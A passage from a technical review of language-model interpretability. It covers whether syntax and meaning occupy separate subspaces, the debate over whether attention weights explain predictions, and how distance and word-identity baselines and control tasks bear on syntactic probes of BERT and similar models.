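Newer studies test the conjecture about separate subspaces more directly. Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, worked mainly with DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. To isolate a sentence's syntax, they averaged the vectors of other sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech. To isolate its meaning, they averaged the vectors of its translations into six languages. They then removed the part of the sentence vector $X$ that lies along one of these averages, $C$:

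$$X - \frac{X\cdot C}{\lVert C\rVert^2}\,C$$

They tested the result in two ways. A linear classifier had to name the sequence of parts of speech, and a search by vector similarity had to find the sentence's paraphrase among its top three results. The figures are for the best layer in each case:

| Removed from the sentence vector | Sequence correct (%) | Paraphrase in top three (%) |
|---|---|---|
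| Nothing | 85 | 85 |
| Its syntactic average | 10 | 90 |
| Its semantic average | 85 | 66 |
| A random syntactic average | 81 | 85 |
| A random semantic average | 85 | 83 |

Removing syntax or meaning damages only the corresponding test, which is much better evidence that the two are separate than Coenen and colleagues' singular values. Acevedo and colleagues also found an asymmetry when they compared which sentences have similar neighbours. Removing syntax made paraphrases look less alike, but removing meaning barely changed how alike sentences with the same syntax looked. This asymmetry seems to depend on the measure, since in the table removing syntax slightly improved the search for paraphrases.

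The separation is also incomplete, since the two averages account for at most about 40% of the squared length of the sentence vectors in the middle layers. A sequence of parts of speech also doesn't determine a parse tree. Acevedo and colleagues compare two sentences with the same sequence but different trees. In "I ate the mango with a spoon", the last three words modify "ate", whereas in "I liked the twist in the plot", they modify "the twist". The researchers found such ambiguity rare in samples of their data, but the method can't show whether the model distinguishes the two trees.

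Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, asked what kind of transformation is needed to separate syntax from meaning. They trained maps that sort a vector's dimensions into a syntactic block, a semantic block and a remainder. Some maps could only reorder neurons, others could rotate the space, and the most flexible could also stretch it. Syntax and meaning separated clearly into subspaces even though they shared neurons, which fits Hernandez and Andreas's finding. For language models, they tested whether a sentence's nearest neighbours in each block shared its grammatical template or its meaning. This is evidence that syntax and meaning can be read separately, but it doesn't test whether the model uses them separately.

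Subspaces that control grammatical behaviour may not be purely syntactic. *Causal Drawbridges* (2026) studies questions such as "What did she go out and buy?", which take a word out of one of two joined phrases and vary in acceptability. The study trained subspaces that govern how language models treat such sentences, then projected 100,000 short passages from books onto them. Passages on the "acceptable" side tended to contain "to" expressing a purpose, "for" introducing a consequence, or "just" marking that one event closely preceded another. This pattern comes from a qualitative reading, but it suggests that the subspaces represent how two events are related as well as how the phrases are joined.

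## The view that attention weights do not explain a model's behaviour

An attention head can closely follow a grammatical relation and still have little effect on the model's predictions. Sceptics argue more broadly that attention weights are poor evidence of how a model reaches its output. They first made this argument in 2019 about models simpler than BERT, and part of it depends on how those models work. Other objections follow from how attention is calculated and apply directly to BERT.

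### The dispute over "attention is not explanation"

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied models that first read a text with a recurrent network, which processes the words in sequence, both forwards and backwards. Each word's vector can therefore reflect the whole text before a single attention layer combines the vectors into one. A final layer uses the result for a task such as classifying a film review or answering a question.

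If the weights explain a prediction, the words with the largest weights should also matter most by other measures. Jain and Wallace used two. The gradient measures how fast the prediction changes when a word's input changes slightly, and the leave-one-out score measures how much it changes when the word is deleted. They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of words and 0 if they are unrelated. The ranges cover the different classes in each task:

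| Task | Gradient, recurrent model | Leave-one-out, recurrent model | Gradient, model without recurrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Hockey or baseball posts | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes in hospital notes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Questions on CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

The correlations are weak for the recurrent models but much higher for the model in the last column, which processes each word separately before attention. Much of the weakness therefore seems to come from the recurrent network mixing information from different words. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that unimportant words, whose order is nearly arbitrary, could also lower τ. But that noise should affect every comparison, and the gradient and leave-one-out rankings generally agreed with each other much better than either did with attention.

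Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights and kept everything else the same. Shuffling the weights at random often barely moved the prediction, even when one word had held a large share of the attention. For classification tasks, they also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by at most 0.01. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative ones highlighted "was", but the prediction was effectively the same. The main exception was hospital notes that the model classified as showing diabetes, where changing the weights did change the output, probably because a few telling words determine the prediction.

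A small example shows why such alternatives are easy to find. Suppose three words have scores of 4, 2 and 0, and a classifier uses only their weighted average. Weights of (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) and (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) both give an average of 2.0. The second set makes the middle word look decisive, but the classifier's output is the same with either set.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, reply that the freedom to change the weights without changing the prediction is unsurprising, since a review has 179 tokens on average and the model reduces them to a single number. They also object that Jain and Wallace generated new weights for each text separately, bypassing the part of the model that normally computes them. Nobody had shown that a trained model would produce such weights.

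They therefore ran four tests. In the first, they forced the attention layer to weight all words equally. This lowered F1 by less than one point on the two news tasks, so they dropped those tasks, arguing that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". In the second, they retrained the model from eight different random starts. For notes without diabetes, the weights already varied a lot between runs, which makes Jain and Wallace's alternative weights for those notes less striking.

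For the third test, they trained a whole model to match the original's predictions while keeping its attention weights as different as possible. The new models classified about as well as the originals, and their attention weights differed from the originals' by an average Jensen-Shannon divergence above 0.4, out of a maximum of 0.69. The weights were still harder to change than Jain and Wallace's text-by-text search suggested, except on a set of short film-review sentences, where they could change almost freely.

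The fourth test passed the weights on to a simpler network that looks at each word in isolation. The figures are F1 scores:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
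| Model trained to differ | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights help the simple network on every task, while the alternative weights are worse than equal weights on both sets of film reviews. So the original weights contain information about which words matter. The test shows that a second network can use this information, but not how much the first network relied on it.

Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that the correlation results are convincing, and their own third test confirms that very different attention weights can accompany the same predictions. They conclude that whether the weights explain a model's behaviour depends on what one wants from an explanation. A plausible explanation makes sense to a person, whereas a faithful one describes how the model reached its output. Given their results, attention could still be a plausible explanation, but they warn against treating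 it as the only faithful one.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested faithfulness by setting attention weights to zero and rescaling the rest to sum to 1. Their models classified texts by topic or review rating, and the main ones applied attention to sentences. In these, they removed either the sentence with the largest weight or a random one. In about 8% to 12% of texts, the decision changed only when they removed the top sentence, while in at most about 3% it changed only when they removed the random one. The weights are therefore informative, but in 84% to 90% of texts neither removal changed the decision.

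They next removed items one after another until the decision changed. If attention ranked items by importance, removing them in order of attention should change the decision quickly. Yet in ten of the 16 models that mixed words before attention, the gradient's order required fewer removals than attention's for more than half of the texts. In models without such mixing, attention did as well as the gradient or better, which matches Jain and Wallace's result for models without recurrence.

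### What carries over to BERT

None of these experiments used BERT, and Serrano and Smith warn that models with many attention heads might behave differently. In the recurrent models, information had already passed between the words before attention, which is probably why shuffling the weights changed so little. In BERT, information passes between words only through attention, so shuffling the weights in all 144 attention heads would presumably ruin its predictions. Shuffling the weights in just one head might still change little, because the other 143 might make up for it.

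Clark and colleagues reply to Jain and Wallace that they are studying what BERT has learned, not explaining its predictions. This is a good defence of the claim that syntax can be read from the weights. Each attention head computes exactly one matrix for a given input. If the largest weights in that matrix link objects to their verbs, they do so even if another matrix would have produced the same output. But the defence does not support the claim that BERT uses those links, and several features of attention make it risky to infer influence from a large weight.

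### Large weights on the separator

BERT's attention heads give much of their weight to the separator, an artificial token that ends each segment of text. In Clark and colleagues' sample of Wikipedia passages, separators received over half of the attention in layers 6 to 10. A typical passage had 128 tokens, including two separators, so evenly spread attention would have given the separators about 1/64 of the total.

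Clark and colleagues prefer a "no-op" explanation, in which inactive attention heads attend to the separator. If the separator instead collected information about the whole passage for other heads to pick up, its own attention should be spread over many words, but more than 90% of it goes to itself and the other separator. To test the no-op explanation, they measured the gradient of BERT's error in filling in blanks with respect to each attention weight. From layer 5 on, the gradients for the separator are very small, so slightly changing the attention to it hardly affects the output.

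A small gradient does not show that BERT could do without the separator. The weights in a row must sum to 1, so any weight taken from the separator has to go to other tokens, where it may do harm. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, found that large left-to-right models such as Llama 2 give high weights to the first few tokens of a text, whatever those tokens mean, and called these tokens "attention sinks". When they dropped the sinks from the model's memory during long texts, its predictions collapsed, and keeping just four initial tokens was enough to prevent this. The model needs tokens that can take the excess weight, even if they give it no useful information.

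Attention to the separator is less of a problem for the syntactic tests than it seems. Clark and colleagues ignored artificial tokens when they looked for the largest weight in a row, so an attention head could give 0.95 to the separator and 0.03 to the right verb and still count as correct. However, they report that including these tokens makes no significant difference to accuracy for most heads.

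### Large weights on short vectors

An attention weight multiplies a value vector, so its effect also depends on how long that vector is. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, rewrite an attention head's output for token $i$ as

$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (xW^V + b^V)\,W^O$$

where $x_j$ is token $j$'s current vector, $W^V$ and $b^V$ turn it into a value, and $W^O$ is the attention head's part of the matrix that the layer applies to its outputs. They measure token $j$'s contribution by the length $\lVert\alpha_{ij} f(x_j)\rVert$, which is the weight times the length of the transformed value. Here is a made-up case for the update of "pasta", with vectors of two numbers:

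| Token | Weight | Transformed value | Length | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separator | 0.70 | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| "cook" | 0.25 | (3, 4) | 5 | 1.25 |
| "pasta" | 0.05 | (0, 2) | 2 | 0.10 |

The separator has nearly three times the weight of "cook" but contributes less than a third as much.

Kobayashi and colleagues found a similar pattern in BERT-base. In 992 of the Wikipedia passages from Clark and colleagues' study, separators with large weights tended to have short transformed value vectors, with a rank correlation of −0.69. The correlation was −0.34 for the opening token, −0.25 for commas and full stops, and only −0.06 for all other tokens. This supports the idea that attention to the separator has little effect, and it explains how, since the short vectors offset the large weights. BERT also reduces the influence of frequent words through shorter vectors, not smaller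 weights. Rarer words tend to have longer vectors (a rank correlation of 0.75), but a word's weight is almost unrelated to its frequency (0.06).

For ordinary words, the correction is probably modest. Within an attention head, lengths typically range from 0.78 to 1.22 times the average, a ratio of about 1.6. A word with more than 1.6 times the weight of the next-highest word will therefore usually contribute more too. The correction might even strengthen the case that attention encodes syntax, since many governors are verbs and nouns, which tend to be rarer than articles and punctuation marks.

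Kobayashi and colleagues tested word alignment in a German-to-English translation model, not dependency relations. Attention weights alone missed some of the links between words. Choosing the source word with the largest contribution gave an error rate of 25.0% in the best layer, compared with 29.8% for choosing the word with the largest weight.

Length is still an imperfect measure of influence because it doesn't account for direction. If a fourth token in the example contributed (−0.75, −1.00), it would cancel the contribution of "cook", although both contributions have a length of 1.25. Later layers may also make no use of the direction in which a long vector points.

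### Different weights with the same output

In the example with scores of 4, 2 and 0, two sets of weights gave the same average. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) proves that this also happens in BERT's attention heads when the input is long enough.

For an input of $n$ tokens, an attention head's output is $AT$, where $A$ is the attention matrix and the rows of $T$ are the tokens' transformed values. Each row of $T$ has 768 numbers, but the head computes it from a value of only 64 numbers, so the rank of $T$ (the number of linearly independent rows) is at most 64. If $n$ is larger than 64, some nonzero changes $z$ to a row of $A$ satisfy $zT = 0$, and adding one does not change the output. The changes that satisfy this equation form a space of at least $n-64$ dimensions, called the null space.

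The new weights must also sum to 1, so the numbers in $z$ must sum to 0. This condition removes at most one dimension:

$$\dim\{z : zT = 0,\ \textstyle\sum_j z_j = 0\} \;\ge\; n - 65$$

Finally, no weight may be negative, but a softmax always produces positive weights, so a small enough change keeps them positive. A 128-token input thus leaves at least 63 independent ways to change each row without any effect. In the three-word example, where each value is a single number, the only such change is in the direction (−0.3, 0.6, −0.3). Adding this to (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) gives (0.1, 0.8, 0.1).

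The problem mostly does not affect short sentences, because up to 64 rows can all be independent. Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, tested this in a one-layer model trained on film reviews and found that the rank matched the number of tokens up to 64 and then stopped rising. Most treebank sentences are well below that limit, so the proof hardly affects the dependency tests. It matters more for Clark and colleagues' coreference test, which used documents of up to 128 tokens, and for their figures on the separator. Even in a short sentence, though, some changes to the weights may have too little effect to matter.

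Bhardwaj and colleagues also found a gap in the proof. An attention head can't produce every matrix that the null space allows, because its scores come from queries and keys of 64 numbers, which limits the rank of the score matrix. The weights are therefore unique more often than Brunner and colleagues' argument implies, though they are still not guaranteed to be. Bhardwaj and colleagues propose changes to the architecture that make the weights easier to identify, and they report no loss of performance on ten text-classification datasets.

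Brunner and colleagues' remedy is "effective attention", which subtracts from each row of weights the part that lies in the null space. In the three-word example, both sets of weights have the same effective attention, (0.4, 0.2, 0). It gives the right output, 0.4 × 4 + 0.2 × 2 = 2.0, but the weights sum to 0.6, so they are no longer shares. In other cases they can be negative. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a variant called "efficient attention" that is meant to be unique and still sum to 1.

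Sun and Marasović (2021), in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, compared ordinary and effective attention in BERT-base after fine-tuning it on five language-understanding tasks. They used a classifier to sort the attention matrices by visual pattern. On a paraphrase task, vertical stripes, which mostly indicate attention to artificial tokens, appeared in 46.7% of matrices with ordinary attention and 16.6% with effective attention. Blocks, which indicate attention within one of the two sentences, rose from 3.4% to 25.5%. In the final layer, the separator and punctuation lost most of their prominence on most tasks with effective attention, while nouns, pronouns and verbs gained prominence. The opening token kept its weight, which conflicts with Kobayashi and colleagues' finding that it contributes little. Fine-tuning may explain the difference, since it trains BERT to use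 that token for its answer.

The size of these changes is puzzling because the two kinds of attention should normally be identical in inputs of up to 64 tokens, and Brunner and colleagues report that sentence pairs from the same paraphrase dataset average 58. Sun and Marasović state the condition in terms of the maximum input length, which was 128 tokens. If they included the blank tokens used to pad short inputs to that length, the calculation would find a null space even in short texts. Part of the difference could then come from padding rather than from how BERT processes the words.

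### Attention to mixed vectors

A weight in layer 8 links two positions in the text, but by then the vector at each position contains information from many words. Brunner and colleagues used gradients to estimate how much each input token contributed to BERT's vectors. After the first layer, the median contribution of a token to the vector at its own position was 30.6%. The median fell to 14.4% by layer 6 and 10.7% by the last layer. In the last two layers, a different token contributed the most 30% of the time.

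They conclude that many earlier findings may need re-examining, including those of Clark and colleagues and of Coenen and colleagues. The model-wide attention vector is a clear example, because it treats weights from layers 1 and 12 as describing the same two words. The words remain recognisable, however. A linear map followed by a search for the nearest input vector in the sentence identified 93% of tokens from their last-layer vectors. Associating a position with its word is therefore reasonable, but an attention head that attends to a verb's position may be picking up information from other positions.

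Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, offer two ways to trace attention back to the input. The simpler one, attention rollout, assumes that half of each new vector comes from the old vector at the same position and half comes from attention. For a layer with attention matrix $W_l$, averaged over its attention heads, this gives

$$A_l = 0.5\,W_l + 0.5\,I, \qquad \tilde{A}_l = A_l\,\tilde{A}_{l-1}$$

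where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\tilde{A}_l$ holds the estimated shares of the input tokens after layer $l$. For the first layer, $\tilde{A}_1 = A_1$.

Take "chefs cook pasta" again, with two layers. Suppose that after the first layer the estimated shares are as in the first three rows below, and that in the second layer "pasta" gives weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 to the three positions. Adding the old vector turns these weights into 0.05, 0.40 and 0.55. Rollout multiplies each by the matching row and adds up the results:

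| Vector | from "chefs" | from "cook" | from "pasta" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "chefs" after layer 1 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| "cook" after layer 1 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| "pasta" after layer 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| "pasta" after layer 2 | 0.215 | 0.300 | 0.485 |

The attention weight from "pasta" to "cook" is 0.8, but only 30% of the new vector for "pasta" comes from the word "cook". More than a fifth comes from "chefs", mostly through the vector for "cook", which already contains information from "chefs".

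The second method, attention flow, treats each attention weight as the capacity of a link and computes the most that could flow from an input token to a given vector. The smallest weight on a path limits the flow along it, whereas rollout multiplies the weights along the path.

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout and flow on a small six-layer model that predicts whether the next verb should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the model has to rely on "key". They replaced each token in turn with a blank and compared the effect on the prediction with the attention from the opening token in the last layer. The rank correlation was 0.29 for ordinary attention weights, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. But neither method reliably isolates the subject. In one sentence that the model handled correctly, both gave fairly high values to the subject "article" and also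 to the distracting noun "systems".

The advantage nearly vanished in DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, after fine-tuning to classify film reviews. In that model, the correlation with gradients was 0.09 for ordinary weights, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) adds that Abnar and Zuidema did not use benchmarks that define relevance independently of BERT. Rollout also ignores the lengths of the value vectors, and it averages the attention heads in each layer, which hides any specialised head. It can correct a naive reading of the weights, but it does little to show whether a particular head tracks grammatical objects.

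### The debate in 2026

Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, review the dispute and take a middle position. They argue that attention patterns can suggest what an attention head might do, but only changing or removing the head can show whether the model depends on it. They cite recent work that reduces toxic output by altering selected heads, which requires knowing what those heads cause as well as what they attend to.

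Kadem and Zheng adopt a standard by which an explanation is faithful if removing the parts identified as important damages performance and removing the other parts doesn't. This assumes that the effect of removing one part does not depend on which others are present. They acknowledge that the assumption often fails in neural networks, where later components can compensate for a missing attention head. Removing a head can also put the model in a state it never encountered in training, so a drop in performance does not prove that performance depended on that head's particular pattern of attention.

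## Do the results show syntax, or word distance and word identity?

Words in a grammatical relation are usually close together, and many words nearly always have the same kind of governor. A probe could therefore score well by detecting how far apart two words are, or which words they are, without detecting any grammar. The strength of each study's evidence for syntax depends on how well the study rules this out.

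### What distance alone can achieve

Petrini and Ferrer-i-Cancho (2022), in *The distribution of syntactic dependency distances*, give a formula for how far apart linked words would be if word order were random. In a sentence of $n$ words, the chance that two linked words are $d$ positions apart would be

$$p(d) = \frac{n-d}{\binom{n}{2}}$$

If the links in a 20-word sentence joined random pairs of words, on average 10% would join neighbours and 9.5% would join words two positions apart. Real sentences have far more links between neighbours. Hewitt and Manning's baseline, which links each word to the next, recovers 48.9% of the links in the Penn Treebank.

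Studies of single attention heads usually account for word distance with a positional baseline, as *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) does for a translation model. Coenen and colleagues report no such baseline for their attention probe, which distinguished related from unrelated word pairs with 85.8% accuracy on balanced data.

A rough estimate shows how large the problem could be. A 20-word sentence has 190 word pairs if order is ignored, of which 19 are related and 171 are not. Of the 190 pairs, 19 are neighbours and 18 are two positions apart, which makes 37 close pairs. Assume that 75% of relations span at most two words. The close pairs then include 14.25 related pairs on average and 22.75 unrelated ones. The rule "related if at most two words apart" gets 75% of related pairs right and 148.25 of the 171 unrelated pairs, so its accuracy on balanced data is

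$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(0.75 + \frac{148.25}{171}\right) \approx 0.81$$

That would put the attention probe only five points ahead. The 75% is an assumption. If it were 65%, the rule would score 75%, and if it were 84%, the rule would match the probe. The even simpler rule "related if adjacent" scores 72%, based on the measured share of neighbours.

Data in Vigneaux and colleagues show that the distance between a word and its governor varies with the grammatical relation. In the Penn Treebank, nine in ten adjectival modifiers are at most two words from their governor. Including nine in ten subjects requires a limit of seven words, and including nine in ten adverbial clauses requires a limit of 17.

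Two details of the set-up could also shift the estimate. The rule scores 79% instead of 81% if a pair counts as related in only one of its two orders. But it does better in long sentences, scoring 84% at 40 words, and these contribute most of the unrelated pairs because the number of pairs grows with the square of sentence length.

The attention probe's input doesn't include word positions, but they can be inferred from the attention weights. Some of BERT's attention heads attend mostly to the previous or next word, so a large attention weight in one of them indicates that two words are adjacent. A linear classifier needs only a few of these attention weights to approximate the distance rule. Clark and colleagues' parsing results are better evidence of syntax, because their best probe clearly beat a baseline that used word distances.

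Distance is also a legitimate clue to grammar. Eisner and Smith (2005), in *Parsing with Soft and Hard Constraints on Dependency Length*, made some simple parsers more accurate in English and Chinese by adding a factor for the length of each link. BERT may well use distance in the same way. But a probe that detects only distance shows that BERT represents word order, which was already clear from its input.

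### Control tasks

A probe might also memorise the answers for particular words. Hewitt and Liang (2019) measure this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* by training the same kind of probe on an arbitrary task. For parts of speech, they give each word in the vocabulary a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. For governors, they randomly assign each word one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last.

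Suppose "the" draws the last word, "chef" and "pasta" draw the first, and "cooked" draws itself. In "the chef cooked the pasta", the correct answer is then "pasta" for both articles and the first "the" for both nouns. Nothing in English grammar predicts these answers, so the probe has to learn them word by word. Hewitt and Liang define

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

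They tested probes on ELMo's first contextual layer. A bilinear probe compares two word vectors using a single learned matrix, and one version applies dropout to its inputs.

| Task and probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Governor, bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
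| Governor, bilinear with dropout | 90.4 | 73.7 | 16.7 |
| Governor, one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

The probe with a hidden layer finds more governors than the bilinear probe, but it learns the arbitrary rules even better than the real ones. Its extra accuracy is therefore weak evidence about ELMo. (The paper's text gives 16.7 as the selectivity of the plain bilinear probe, but its table shows that this figure belongs to the version with dropout.)

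A probe can score well using word identity alone. When Hewitt and Liang replaced ELMo's context layers with an untrained network, a bilinear probe still found 79.9% of governors. Its selectivity was −4.3, which suggests it relied heavily on recognising words.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks reward pure memorisation, because they give a word such as "love" only one label even though it can be a noun or a verb in English. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels, which would make it the least selective probe in the study, but other tests there suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly the labels can be described given the word vectors. Control tasks are still used, and the review *Understanding AI from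 the Inside* (2026) presents them as a baseline for probes.

For attention probes, the bigger problem is that these control tasks don't test for distance. A rule that always picks the next word as the governor is right for 26.3% of words in the Penn Treebank. On the control task, it can be right only for the second-to-last word of a sentence, and only if that word was randomly assigned "attach to the last word". In 20-word sentences, that is one word in 60, or 1.7%. The rule's selectivity is therefore about 25 points, higher than any governor probe's in the table, although it uses neither a language model nor any grammar.

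### A fairer control for attention

A fair test would match every related pair with an unrelated pair that has the same distance, order and word classes. In "cooked some fresh pasta", the verb "cooked" governs the noun "pasta" three words later. In "cooked for the guests", "guests" is also a noun three words after "cooked", but its governor in the Stanford scheme is "for". On these matched pairs, any rule based only on distance, order and word class would score 50%, so a higher score would have to come from other information in the attention weights.

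An alternative that takes less work would be to shuffle the labels "related" and "unrelated" among word pairs at the same distance and retrain the probe. A probe that detected only distance would do equally well on the shuffled labels. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses this kind of control in testing whether a model's internal state at some point in its written reasoning is enough to produce the right answer. States from earlier positions succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position. The paper therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position and retrains the probe. All 50 probes in its main analysis did better on the real labels.

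Nobody seems to have published an attention probe that controls for word distance or word identity, though two studies come close. *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure* (2024) compares word pairs at the same distance in the sentence and tests whether those closer in the parse tree interact more strongly in a model's predictions. This controls for distance, but it measures the joint effect of two words on the output instead of the attention between them.

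*Syntactic Perturbations Reveal Representational Correlates of Hierarchical Phrase Structure* (2021) swapped neighbouring words and measured how much the model's vectors changed. Neighbouring words are always the same distance apart in the sentence, but their distance in the parse tree varies. The size of the change correlated with tree distance, and controlling for changes in the attention weights made this correlation much weaker but did not eliminate it. Attention therefore seems to respond to tree structure in a way that the swapped words' distance in the sentence can't explain. But swaps across a phrase boundary also tend to involve different word classes from swaps within a phrase, which could account for some of the effect.

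### Nearby words mislead structural probes

There is more evidence about word distance for word vectors than for attention. Diego-Simón and colleagues (2025) trained structural and polar probes on BERT-large, Llama 2 and Mistral vectors from ordinary English text. They then tested the probes on 80,000 artificial sentences in which they could vary one factor at a time.

Adverbs were inserted between subject and verb to change only the distance between them, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves". A distance of three words lowered accuracy on this link by about 40 percentage points. Accuracy fell more slowly for the polar probe, which also learns the types of relations.

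Nouns between the subject and the verb caused further errors. In sentences like "The keys to the cabinet are big", the probes tended to link the verb to "cabinet" as well as to "keys". This was less of a problem with BERT-large, whose attention runs in both directions. The polar probe made more mistakes when the intervening noun had the same number as the subject, as in "The key to the cabinet". Word distances are the same in both versions, so the probe must also be responding to grammatical number.

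Overall, the probes still did far better than a baseline that relies on word distance. Diego-Simón and colleagues point out that most links in the training data join neighbouring words, which could bias a probe towards close words even if the model's vectors represent distant links equally well. Their results therefore show a bias in the probes, but not necessarily in the models.

### Accuracy relation by relation

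A relation could be hard to recover because it spans long distances or because it links a wide variety of words. *Probing for Labeled Dependency Trees* found that relations with a larger set of possible words were harder for a linear probe and also tended to span longer distances. Vigneaux and colleagues later tried to separate the two effects, using the share of links that their probes recovered for each of 42 relations in five models.

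Averaged over relations, accuracy fell steeply over the first few words of distance and then levelled off, but the pattern varied by relation. For auxiliaries and negation, accuracy fell almost exactly in line with the logarithm of the distance. For complement clauses, as in "I think he needs cookies", it hardly fell at all, although these links span a very wide range of distances. A probe that simply favoured nearby words would not produce that result.

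To measure variety, Vigneaux and colleagues used a version of entropy that counts similar words as partly the same:

$$H = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2\sum_y Z_{xy}\,p(y)$$

Here $p(x)$ is the share of the relation's links that have $x$ as governor, and $Z_{xy}$ is the similarity of two words' vectors, from 0 to 1. Suppose a relation has only two governors, each in half of the cases. If their similarity is 0, as it might be for "cook" and "resign", $H$ is 1 bit. If it is 0.8, as it might be for "cook" and "bake", $H$ is $-\log_2(0.5 + 0.4) \approx 0.15$ bits.

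For BERT-base, a regression weighted by the number of links per relation gave

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 1.045 - 0.082\,H - 0.252\,m + 0.163\,s$$

where $m$ is the average logarithm of the relation's distances and $s$ is their standard deviation on the same scale. One extra bit of governor diversity lowers the predicted accuracy by about 8 percentage points. Doubling every distance raises $m$ by 0.69 and lowers the prediction by about 17 points. The coefficient for spread is positive, which Vigneaux and colleagues attribute to the extra short links in relations whose distances vary more.

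The other models gave similar results. $R^2$ is the share of the variation between relations that the regression accounts for.

| Model | Best UUAS (%) | Governor diversity | Average log distance | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 81.5 | −0.082 | −0.252 | 0.736 |
| DeBERTa-v3-base | 78.8 | −0.067 | −0.226 | 0.609 |
| ModernBERT-base | 76.2 | −0.056 | −0.216 | 0.700 |
| GPT-2-base | 77.6 | −0.076 | −0.218 | 0.744 |
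| GPT-J-6B | 78.3 | −0.069 | −0.193 | 0.746 |

The agreement among the five rows is weaker evidence than five independent results would be, because every row uses the same 42 relations with the same distances and diversities. Still, the effect of diversity is hard to reconcile with a fully abstract representation of grammar, in which "object of" would be equally easy to find whatever the verb. The diversity of dependents had no comparable effect.

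As a control, Vigneaux and colleagues repeated the analysis on a version of RoBERTa that other researchers had trained on sentences whose words had been shuffled. The best UUAS was only 9.3%, the effect of distance vanished, and the effect of governor diversity changed sign. Vigneaux and colleagues conclude that their findings do not simply come from the treebank or the scoring method.

This control shows that knowing which words tend to occur together is not enough to recover the trees. It can't separate grammar from distance, because training on shuffled sentences removes the clues to both. The score is also strangely low. A random tree for a 20-word sentence uses 19 of the 190 possible links, so it would recover about 10% of the correct ones. Word identity alone should let a probe do better than that, for instance by linking articles to nouns, so something other than missing syntax may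 be lowering this probe's score.

These measurements all concern word vectors, so they do not test Vigneaux and colleagues' conjecture that attention heads cause the effect of governor diversity.

### Sentences made of nonsense

Nonsense sentences can show how much a probe depends on familiar words and plausible combinations of them. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* tests this by replacing many of the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in a treebank with made-up words that have the right endings. For example, "The chef cooks fresh pasta" might become "The drosk blicks plem trast", which has the same correct parse.

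Probes trained on ordinary text did worse on these sentences. With the parser-like probe, which learns only to produce the right tree, UUAS fell by an average of 15.4 points across BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa. BERT still scored 20.4 points above a baseline with access only to individual words and their positions. The structural probe looked weaker. Its lead in rank correlation with the true tree distances, over a baseline that always predicts the most common tree for a sentence of that length, shrank from 0.078 to 0.037. With GPT-2, the structural probe did slightly worse than linking neighbouring words.

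The researchers caution that the probes may be at fault, since they were never trained on such words. The models weren't either, so part of the drop may come from the models' difficulty with unfamiliar strings of letters.

Arps, Kallmeyer and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks*, avoid this problem by using real words. They replaced each content word with one that appears elsewhere in the treebank in the same grammatical context, and they adjusted endings and articles to keep the sentences grammatical. They then tested probes trained on ordinary text, using multilingual BERT and mGPT, a left-to-right model:

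| Language | BERT, UAS on ordinary text (%) | Drop on nonsense | mGPT, UAS on ordinary text (%) | Drop on nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 63.1 | 7.3 | 59.5 | 12.6 |
| English | 74.2 | 3.8 | 58.9 | 5.5 |
| French | 76.0 | 4.4 | 69.6 | 6.2 |
| German | 84.4 | 3.4 | 84.2 | 6.8 |
| Russian | 75.4 | 3.2 | 75.6 | 5.4 |

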